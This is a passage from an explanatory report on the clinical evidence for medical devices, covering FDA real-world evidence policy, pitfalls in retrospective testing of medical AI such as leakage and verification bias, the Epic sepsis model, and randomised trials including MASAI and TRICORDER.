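This comparison is stronger than one with a fixed target because both groups were treated in the same period and hospitals recorded their data in the same way. Its weakness is incomplete follow-up, as the main one-year analysis included only 996 of the stent patients, about 20%, and 2,988 of the surgical patients. Silk Road checked whether patients with complete and incomplete data were similar at the start, but patients who start out similar can still have different outcomes. For example, if 2% of the 996 had a late stroke and 4% of the other stent patients did, the true rate among all stent patients would be about 3.6%. The comparison would be misleading if this gap differed between stent and surgical patients.

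A later study, described in Boston Scientific's *Prospective, Multicenter Evaluation of Transcarotid Artery Revascularization (TCAR) In Standard Risk Patients*, enrolled 344 people between 2022 and 2024, and independent experts assessed the outcomes. It can provide better data on the stent, but it has no randomised surgical group, so it cannot show which treatment is better.

### What changed on patient-level data

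Under the 2017 guidance, FDA expected to be able to verify individual source data (IQVIA, *FDA Updates Guidance on Real-World Evidence for Medical Devices*, 2026). In December 2025, it announced that it would not always require identifiable data on individual patients (Hogan Lovells, *FDA finalizes real-world evidence guidance for device sponsors*).

The new guidance covers individual patient records, whether or not they identify the patient. A company that does not own the data should try to obtain each patient's record where the owner allows access. If it cannot obtain them, it should say who can see them, consider whether the owner could supply them directly to FDA, and explain how their absence affects the evidence. Being unable to obtain the records "does not preclude FDA's evaluation".

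FDA said that the change would apply to "certain" device submissions, and Medical Device Network's *FDA removes patient-identifiable RWE requirement for device submissions* asked which ones. The guidance bases the exception on whether the company can access the records and does not list any types of submission.

AJMC (2025), a healthcare news outlet, groups "aggregate or de-identified data" together in its account of the databases that the old policy made impractical to use. But the two allow very different checks:

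| What FDA receives | Can it repeat or change the analysis? | Can it trace a result to a patient's chart? |
|---|---|---|
| A record for each patient, with identifying details | Yes | Yes, if it has access to the charts |
| A record for each patient, without identifying details | Yes, unless important details such as dates are missing | Only with help from whoever can re-identify the patient |
| Summary figures | Only if the data owner runs the new analysis | Only through the data owner |

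Individual records can help reviewers detect duplicates that they couldn't detect from summary totals. Suppose 1,000 patients receive a valve and 100 die within a year, but 200 of the survivors are counted twice because they visited two hospitals. The summary would show 100 deaths among 1,200 patients, or 8.3% instead of 10%. With individual records, even without names, a reviewer could look for entries with the same valve serial number and operation date.

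Individual patient records also make it possible to correct some errors. In one example in FDA's guidance, a company compared patients in a single-arm study with a control group from a registry that lacked data on an important patient characteristic. The participating hospitals found the data in their own records and added it for each patient, which would have been impossible with only the registry's totals.

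FDA says it made the change because its old policy kept useful databases out of reach. Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, gave cancer and cystic fibrosis registries as examples. Morgan Lewis' *Awash in Data, FDA Removes a Barrier in Real-World Evidence Generation* (2026) likewise expects companies to make more use of large de-identified datasets. The change helps when a database's owner cannot release individual records, but many registries could supply those records with names removed.

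AJMC also says the old policy explains why few drug applications included real-world evidence. The policy can't be the only reason, because FDA had a similar expectation for devices and authorised far more of them with such evidence. IQVIA, which sells health data and related services, says the new guidance does not lower scientific standards. However, summary figures make it harder to check whether a study meets those standards.

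FDA accepted a study based on hospital-level comparisons even before the change. In June 2025 it cleared an expanded use for Clave connectors, which join tubing or syringes to a patient's intravenous line. The main evidence was a published study that linked national infection data to the manufacturer's customer list. The study compared bloodstream infections and related deaths in 1,288 hospitals that used Clave connectors with those in 1,699 hospitals that used other connectors. The data covered more than 17 million line-days, where one line-day is one patient with a central line for one day.

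Hospitals that buy different connectors may also differ in staffing or hygiene. Suppose the connector makes no difference, and well-staffed hospitals have 1 infection per 1,000 line-days while the others have 1.5. If well-staffed hospitals account for 60% of line-days in the Clave group and 40% in the comparison group, the rates will be 1.2 and 1.3. Clave will appear to prevent about 8% of infections, and with millions of line-days the difference will be highly statistically significant. An independent analyst with the customer list could repeat the hospital comparison, but could not use hospital totals to adjust for how ill each patient was.

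### What EU law accepts and requires

EU law also allows real-world evidence for devices, because a manufacturer's clinical evaluation can draw on published clinical experience and monitoring after sale as well as on studies. Manufacturers of implants and class III devices must normally conduct a clinical investigation, but the exceptions include some modifications of their own existing devices. After any device goes on sale, its manufacturer must keep collecting information on safety and performance and update the clinical evaluation. This must include a plan for clinical follow-up, which may use a registry, unless the manufacturer justifies omitting it. Manufacturers of implants and class III devices must update the follow-up report at least once a year.

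## What does a retrospective test of medical AI show, and what does it miss?

The heart valve registries recorded what happened to patients after treatment, whereas studies of AI-enabled devices more often check whether the software gives the right answer. Researchers run the software on hospitals' stored scans or health records and compare its output with a reference diagnosis, such as a biopsy result or the agreed opinion of several specialists. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that this design, called retrospective validation, was the most common among studies that stated their design.

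### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the disease whom the software flags. Specificity is the proportion of patients without the disease whom it clears. In a test on 100 patients with the disease and 100 without it, the software might flag 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. Its sensitivity and specificity would then both be 90%.

Most models produce a score, and the manufacturer or hospital chooses the threshold at which it counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. A curve of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) shows this trade-off at every threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all of them. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Chance alone gives an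 AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

For example, two patients with a disease score 80 and 40, and three without it score 60, 30 and 10. Matching each patient who has the disease with each who doesn't gives six pairs. The patient with the disease has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A good AUC doesn't guarantee that any single threshold will be useful in practice.

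### Why a test of accuracy can do without randomisation

Software can analyse a stored scan without changing it, so researchers can give the same scan to the software, a doctor and a competing product and compare all three answers. Differences between patient groups cannot confound this comparison, as they can in a drug study, where a patient either takes the drug or does not.

FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends testing a diagnostic device and its comparator on the same patients, so that neither gets the easier cases. FDA also recommends that whoever makes the reference diagnosis not see the software's result, which might sway the diagnosis. Developers should not see the test data while building the model.

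In a reader study, several clinicians judge the same cases with and without the software. Ten radiologists might read 200 mammograms twice, some weeks apart, and researchers would use the change in sensitivity and specificity to estimate how much the software helps. The researchers may randomise the order of the readings, because a radiologist who remembers a case will do better the second time, but they don't need to randomise patients.

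A retrospective test can show that doctors find more cancers with the software, but not that patients fare better. Suppose doctors find 800 of 1,000 cancers without the software and 900 with it, so sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%. If they act on half of the 100 extra diagnoses, and earlier treatment saves one in ten of the patients treated, the software prevents five deaths. If the extra cancers grow too slowly ever to cause harm, the same increase in sensitivity prevents no deaths, and some patients have treatment they did not need.

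### Testing for a rare disease

Doctors also need to know how often a positive result is right. This proportion, the positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the results for 10,000 patients are:

| | Half have the disease | 1% have the disease |
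|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct positive results | 4,500 | 90 |
| False positive results | 500 | 990 |
| Positive results that are right | 90% | 90 of 1,080, or about 8% |

Researchers often add extra cases of disease to a test set, because finding 200 cancers at 1% prevalence would take about 20,000 patients. *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies*, a study from one Norwegian hospital, deliberately included far more precancerous and cancerous samples than doctors would see in routine screening. The study acknowledges that its predictive values would be lower in practice.

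Analysts can correct for the extra cancer cases in an enriched test set by giving the healthy patients more weight. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* found that enriched test sets, reweighted to the real cancer rate, gave results statistically similar to those from full screening cohorts. The correction works only if the patients in the test set are typical of others with the same diagnosis.

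### Cases that are too clear

Test sets often contain clearly sick and clearly healthy patients but few in between. Oh and Lopez-Jimenez (2021), in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, measured how this affects accuracy in models that detect severe aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, from electrocardiograms. They trained one model to separate patients with severe stenosis from patients with none. Its specificity was 84% and its AUC 0.91 when tested on the same two kinds of patients. On the full range of patients, including those with milder stenosis, specificity fell to 73% and AUC to 0.86.

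A second model, trained on the full range, reached an AUC of 0.87. The two models were therefore about equally good at telling realistic patients apart, and the first had looked better mainly because its test was easier.

A test can also overstate software's accuracy if it excludes images that the software rejects as too poor to analyse. If the software rejects images from 10 of 100 patients with the disease and flags 81 of the other 90, its sensitivity appears to be 90%. If it would have missed the disease in all 10 rejected images, its true sensitivity is 81%. The FDA suggests reporting this worst case as well as the proportion of images rejected.

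### Patients who never had the reference test

Some reference diagnoses require surgery. In studies of AI that assesses thyroid nodules from ultrasound, researchers generally had a tissue diagnosis only for nodules that surgeons had removed, according to the review *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*. The studies left out nodules that doctors had only monitored, which were probably more often harmless. The review says the AI models' reported performance is likely to be optimistic.

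A hypothetical cancer screening programme in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* shows how large the error can be:

| Imaging result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, imaging detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only one in ten patients with normal images had a biopsy. If patients without a biopsy had cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same imaging result, there were about 50 cancers among the 400 patients with normal images and 67 among the 100 with abnormal images. Imaging would then have detected 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%. The same correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

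The corrected sensitivity is uncertain because it depends on five patients. If the biopsies had found three cancers among patients with normal images, the corrected sensitivity would have been 69%.

### Overlapping data and shortcuts

A model can do well on a test because its training data included the same patients. A brain scan consists of many nearly identical slices, and researchers who divide the slices at random will put some from the same person in both the training and test sets. The scoping review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which accuracy was 94% when the researchers divided the slices at random and 66% when they kept each person's slices together. Only two of the 44 studies in the review met all its criteria for credible results.

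The same error can spread through shared data. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* reports that one version of a popular set of retinal scans had a 92% overlap between its training and test images. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that the highest published scores on two sets of pathology questions came from models whose training data included more than 90% of the test cases. According to the audit, some question sets may be easier than others, so comparing scores across them does not isolate the effect of the overlap.

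A model can also pass a test by using a shortcut, such as signs of which hospital or scanner a scan came from. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 scans from a specialist hospital, where 800 patients have a disease, and 1,000 from a general hospital, where 200 do. A model that recognises only the specialist hospital's scanner, and labels every patient scanned there as diseased, has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity but would be useless at a third hospital. Keeping each patient's scans in the same set doesn't expose this fault, because both hospitals still appear in the training and test sets, but testing at hospitals that supplied no training data would expose it.

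Roberts and colleagues listed shortcuts and patient overlap among the main reasons early COVID-19 chest imaging models failed in practice, according to *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026). Researchers can sometimes see a shortcut by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced a model. *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart scans, found that in the images the model classified worst, the highlighted parts were always structures around the heart. This helps explain those errors, but the model may have used the heart itself in the images it classified correctly.

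### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about 12%, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total.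 Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics.

Part of the gap arose because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers mainly used clinical criteria. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But a higher threshold would also miss more than 67% of cases, and changing the threshold does not affect the AUC.

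A later study at the same hospital found a more basic problem. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures, a lactate test, fluids or antibiotics, and these orders enter the record from which the model calculates its score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays with three different cut-offs:

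| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before those criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore seems to have come from doctors who already suspected it. The earliest scores were also based on less information, which may explain some of the fall. Even so, those are the scores a doctor could learn something new from.

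### What has changed since 2021

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using scores the software had produced during actual care. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Excluding scores produced after doctors' first orders lowered the new version's AUC only slightly, to 0.80–0.90, so it depends much less on doctors' suspicions than the old version did.

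Hospitals still face many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours. The threshold ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale across hospitals, so one hospital could not safely copy another's setting. The study also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count by then, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

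According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. The 2021 results are therefore out of date for the current product but still relevant to many hospitals.

The reference diagnosis remains a problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised therefore does not appear as a missed case, although such patients have the most to gain from an alert. Their definition may also date sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the official time of onset.

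Once an alert is in use, it can also change the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. Suppose 100 patients are developing sepsis, the model flags 80, and early antibiotics prevent it in 40 of those. The records will show 60 sepsis cases, of which the model flagged 40. Its sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 80%, and the 40 patients whose sepsis was prevented count as false alarms.

The error can also favour the model. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, that patient may meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert will look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but note that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived and that the hospitals had already been using the old version's alerts. This is only partly reassuring, because the rate could stay the same if the alerts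 prevented some cases and caused others to be wrongly labelled as sepsis.

### How clinicians respond

The benefit of accurate software depends on how people use it. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 85 of 100 cancers and the software finds 90. The radiologist would find six of the ten cancers the software misses.

| What the radiologist does | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Ignores the software | 85 |
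| Always follows the software | 90 |
| Acts if either of them suspects cancer | 96 |

The third approach finds the most cancers but also produces the most false alarms. A radiologist who always follows the software finds more cancers overall than she would alone, but misses six that she would have caught.

FDA warns that users may be unable to check for themselves whether a complex model's recommendation is appropriate. It considers users more likely to misinterpret a recommendation when they have little training or must act quickly. A reader study captures some of these errors, but the participants know that researchers are assessing them, and the test set may contain far more disease than they normally see. In the example with 1% prevalence, 11 of every 12 positive results are false. Clinicians who see that many false alarms every day may start to dismiss correct alerts too.

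### Before and after, without a control group

Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. Responding to Kamran and colleagues' findings, Epic said that other organisations had published evidence that the original model improved patients' outcomes (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). The strength of such evidence depends on what those outcomes were compared with.

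The simplest way to measure the software's effect is to compare a hospital's results before and after switching it on. If the sepsis death rate falls from 12% to 10%, the software may have caused the drop, but the hospital may also have hired nurses to respond to the alerts, or the rate may already have been falling by two percentage points a year.

The mix of patients can change as well, sometimes because of the software. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis cases a year and 120 of those patients die. The software's alerts then prompt more testing, which identifies 200 more patients with mild sepsis, four of whom die. Even if the software has saved nobody, the death rate among sepsis patients falls from 12% to 10.3% (124 of 1,200).

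To separate these explanations, the hospital needs patients treated over the same period without the software. It could switch on the alerts in randomly chosen wards first and compare them with the wards still waiting. It should count deaths among all patients in both groups of wards, because the alerts can change which patients doctors diagnose with sepsis.

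## What evidence supports the AI devices already on the market?

FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, with a summary of the evidence for most of them. Researchers have used these summaries to study how manufacturers tested their products. Windecker and colleagues reviewed all 903 devices on the list at the end of August 2024. About 77% were for radiology, and 97% had 510(k) clearance.

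### What FDA's summaries contain

For 505 of the 903 devices (56%), Windecker and colleagues found a report of a clinical performance study. For 218 (24%), the manufacturer had stated that it did no such study. The remaining 180 summaries (20%) left the matter unclear. The designs of the 505 studies were:

| Design | Studies | Share of all 505 | Share of the 246 with a stated design |
|---|---|---|---|
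| Retrospective | 193 | 38% | 78% |
| Prospective, not randomised | 41 | 8% | 17% |
| Randomised | 12 | 2% | 5% |
| Not stated | 259 | 51% | – |

The 12 devices with randomised studies make up 1.3% of all 903, though some of the 259 studies with no stated design may also have been randomised. Only 183 of the 505 summaries gave the device's sensitivity, and only 145 had any information on how it performed in men and women separately.

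A later analysis, *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), reached similar figures by a different method. It used the language model GPT-4.1 to read 1,227 summaries of devices authorised up to July 2025. The model found that 54% of the summaries mentioned clinical testing and about 10% described a prospective study. The share describing a prospective study hardly changed over the years, while the share describing tests at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 82% of the model's "prospective" labels.

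### The census of 1,357 devices

A prospective study may measure only a device's accuracy. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) took every AI-enabled device authorised up to 5 December 2025 and looked for trials that measured patient outcomes.

| | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
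| Linked to a peer-reviewed paper | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

The main measure was accuracy or another indirect outcome in 28 of the 34 trials, effects on workflow in three, and outcomes such as death, serious illness or daily function in the other three. Twenty-five trials had 500 participants or fewer. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 as prospective, but they list four as retrospective in their own table.

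These counts depend on how the researchers searched. They took trial registration numbers from FDA's page on each device and looked for papers that cited them. They also searched the medical database PubMed for device and company names combined with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". FDA's pages mainly cover what a manufacturer submitted for authorisation, so they would not normally include a trial that a university started later. A search by product name misses papers that do not name the product in the abstract.

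MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, is the kind of trial that such a search could miss. It tested Transpara, which is authorised in the United States, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The abstract of MASAI's final report contains neither the product's name nor its maker's, and none of the outcome words in the PubMed search. (That report appeared in January 2026, after the census closed, but earlier results were already public.)

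The census also counts only registered trials, and some prospective studies are never registered, so its figures are best read as minimums. If 10% of the summaries that Li and colleagues analysed describe prospective testing, that is about 120 devices, compared with 34 in the census. Even a large undercount, however, would not change the main finding that few devices have trials measuring patient outcomes. If the search had missed nine in ten of the devices with such trials, the true number would be 30, or 2.2% of the list.

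Implants can reach the market without proof of clinical impact. All six implanted AI devices in Windecker and colleagues' survey came through 510(k), which does not require such proof. Abulibdeh and colleagues contrast AI with drugs and implants, believing that nobody can adopt either without this proof, but they are wrong about implants. The survey did not include devices without AI for comparison, as Windecker and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show that AI devices have weaker evidence than other devices.

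### Do manufacturers recall untested devices more often?

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined recalls among the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had surveyed. By the end of August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation.

| Clinical study in FDA's summary | Devices | Recalled |
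|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Unclear | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. But this comparison is not randomised, and the groups may differ in other ways, most obviously in hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. Equipment can overheat or break regardless of how the model was tested.

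If 40% of the devices without a clinical study included hardware, compared with 20% of those with one, the recall rates would be 6.1% and 4.1% even if the studies made no difference to recalls. Devices without a study would then be recalled about 50% more often. For hardware alone to explain the whole threefold gap, the shares would have to be about 57% and 5%, which seems too extreme.

After adjusting for hardware, medical specialty and many other factors, Ren and colleagues found that devices with unclear information had a hazard ratio for recall of 1.39 compared with devices that had a clinical study. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, was 0.84 to 3.52. It includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference, but also with a risk more than three times as high. Ren and colleagues report an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability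 that the ratio was above 1. For a conventional 95% interval to be entirely above 1, that probability would have to be at least 97.5%.

For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The intervals around both estimates extended from under 2% to over 12%.

The adjustment may have removed some of a real effect along with the confounding. The model adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after the device went on sale. If poor testing leads to malfunctions, and malfunctions lead to reports and then a recall, comparing only devices with similar reports hides part of the harm. The model also pulled weak associations towards 1 to avoid false findings. Other confounders remain possible. Users have more chances to discover a fault in a widely used device,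 and a careful manufacturer may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

### What missing public evidence implies

A device without a published study may still be safe and useful. The manufacturer may have submitted unpublished data to FDA, and FDA also receives reports of malfunctions and injuries after sale. For some products, a trial of patient outcomes would add little. If software only measures the volume of an organ on a scan, and doctors already know how to use that measurement, a good test of the software's accuracy may be enough.

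When evidence is missing, a hospital can't check a claim of benefit for itself. 510(k) clearance doesn't show that a device helps patients, because the effect of the earlier device it was compared with may also be unknown. A clean recall record doesn't show benefit either, since software that doctors ignore will rarely cause harm but won't help anyone. Some harm also goes unreported. If both the software and the radiologist miss a cancer, the patient may never learn that the software was involved, and nobody will file a report.

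### MASAI: a randomised trial inside a screening programme

Trials of AI can be large and fit into ordinary care. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard reading, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read those with high scores while one read the rest. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

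*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnostic performance.

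| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the MASAI trial, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin. The 12% fall was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that hospitals can save a great deal of radiologists' time without missing many more cancers, but weaker evidence that they will miss fewer.

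The higher sensitivity was statistically significant, but it should be interpreted cautiously because finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if interval cancers stay the same. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If both groups had had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

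Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. Screening detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. On these figures, about one interval cancer was avoided for every seven extra detections, although the margin of error is wide. The other extra detections may be cancers that a later screening would have found at a more advanced stage, or that would never have needed treatment.

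In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel leans towards seeing a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Those features are encouraging, but harmless cancers can have them too. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

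Randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy have a similar limit. In one trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted growths on the video, compared with 40.4% without it. The trial did not measure later cancers. Sánchez also describes a before-and-after study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate without the software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. Something else may have caused the fall, but a trial that only compares doctors with and without AI on the day would not detect a loss of skill.

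### A stethoscope that doctors seldom used

TRICORDER, a trial in British general practice, found that giving practices an AI stethoscope did not increase new diagnoses of heart failure. The stethoscope records heart sounds and an electrocardiogram for 15 seconds. Three algorithms, all with regulatory approval, then check for a weakened heart, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 practices with about 1.55 million registered patients. Staff in 96 of the practices received the stethoscopes and training. The researchers counted diagnoses using National Health Service records, so the trial combined randomisation with real-world data.

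After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the practices with the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in the others (0.86 to 1.02). Staff had used the stethoscope for 12,725 examinations, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients. Use declined in some practices because the device added steps and did not connect well with their record systems, according to Medcalf's article for Imperial College London, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*.

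In a more favourable comparison from the same article, patients examined with the stethoscope had nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses and three times as many irregular heart rhythms as patients who were not. Medcalf takes this as a sign that the device performed well. But this comparison is also confounded by indication, because doctors are more likely to listen to the heart of someone who is breathless or has palpitations, and such patients would have had more diagnoses anyway.

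The algorithms could still be useful despite the randomised result. Even if diagnoses of heart failure had doubled among the examined patients, the total for all the practices would have risen by less than 2%, assuming these patients were no more likely than others to have the condition. The trial could not have detected so small a rise. TRICORDER tested what happens when a health service hands out the device and trains its staff, which is the relevant question for a health service deciding whether to buy it.

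### Language models in the clinic

Researchers have also begun to randomise clinicians to work with or without a large language model. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, wrote their notes in an electronic record. For 52 of them, a language model automatically checked the notes and warned of possible mistakes. The other 51 used the same record system without the model.

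The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

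The adjustment changed the direction of the result, which can happen when researchers randomise 103 clinicians instead of thousands of patients. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics were sicker, the raw percentages would be misleading.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts reviewing the clinicians' records were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had used the model. Patient outcomes did not change, possibly because treatment failure was rare and many patients would have recovered whatever the clinician did. Another possible reason is that clinicians often did not follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the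 advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if a newer model gave better advice, that alone would not make clinicians follow it.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the model was safe but warn that the trial could not rule out rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went into hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the model. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would require more than 100,000 patients.

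A smaller American trial had a more favourable result on an easier test. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this trial, which covered 107 patients with suspected inherited disease of the heart muscle. Specialists preferred cardiologists' assessments made with a language model in 46.7% of cases and those made without it in 32.7%. This preference was the trial's main outcome, and the Kenyan trial suggests that better-looking assessments may not lead to better health.

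### Thirty-one trials in heart care

Ong and colleagues searched for every randomised trial of AI in cardiovascular care up to April 2026 and found 31, nearly all published since 2021. This confirms that researchers can run such trials in many settings. The census linked 12 cardiovascular devices to registered trials, but the review can't be used to check that count directly because it includes tools that FDA may never have assessed.

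Ong and colleagues counted 22 of the 31 trials as showing a significant benefit on the main outcome. At least one of those 22, a trial of software for guiding stent placement, showed only that AI was no worse than the alternative. Most of the trials measured steps in care, such as how long a scan took or how many new diagnoses doctors made. Ong and colleagues rated seven trials at low risk of bias, 15 as raising some concerns and nine at high risk. A common problem was that patients and doctors knew who had the AI.

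Only three trials had what Ong and colleagues call a hard clinical outcome as their main measure, and all three favoured AI:

| Use of AI | Patients | Main outcome | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading electrocardiograms of hospital patients in Taiwan | 15,965 | Death within 90 days | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Decision support after a stroke, in China | 21,603 | New stroke, heart attack or death from vascular disease within three months | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
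| Guiding a procedure for persistent atrial fibrillation, in Europe and the United States | 357 | Return of atrial fibrillation within 12 months | 0.30 (0.21 to 0.57) |

The Taiwanese result is only just statistically significant, but knowing who had the AI can hardly bias a count of deaths. Ong and colleagues pooled the Chinese stroke trial with two other trials of image-based decision support and found that major cardiovascular events were 26% less frequent with AI. The pooled result was no longer statistically significant when they left out any one of the three trials, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

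## How do the standards proposed for AI software compare with those for drugs?

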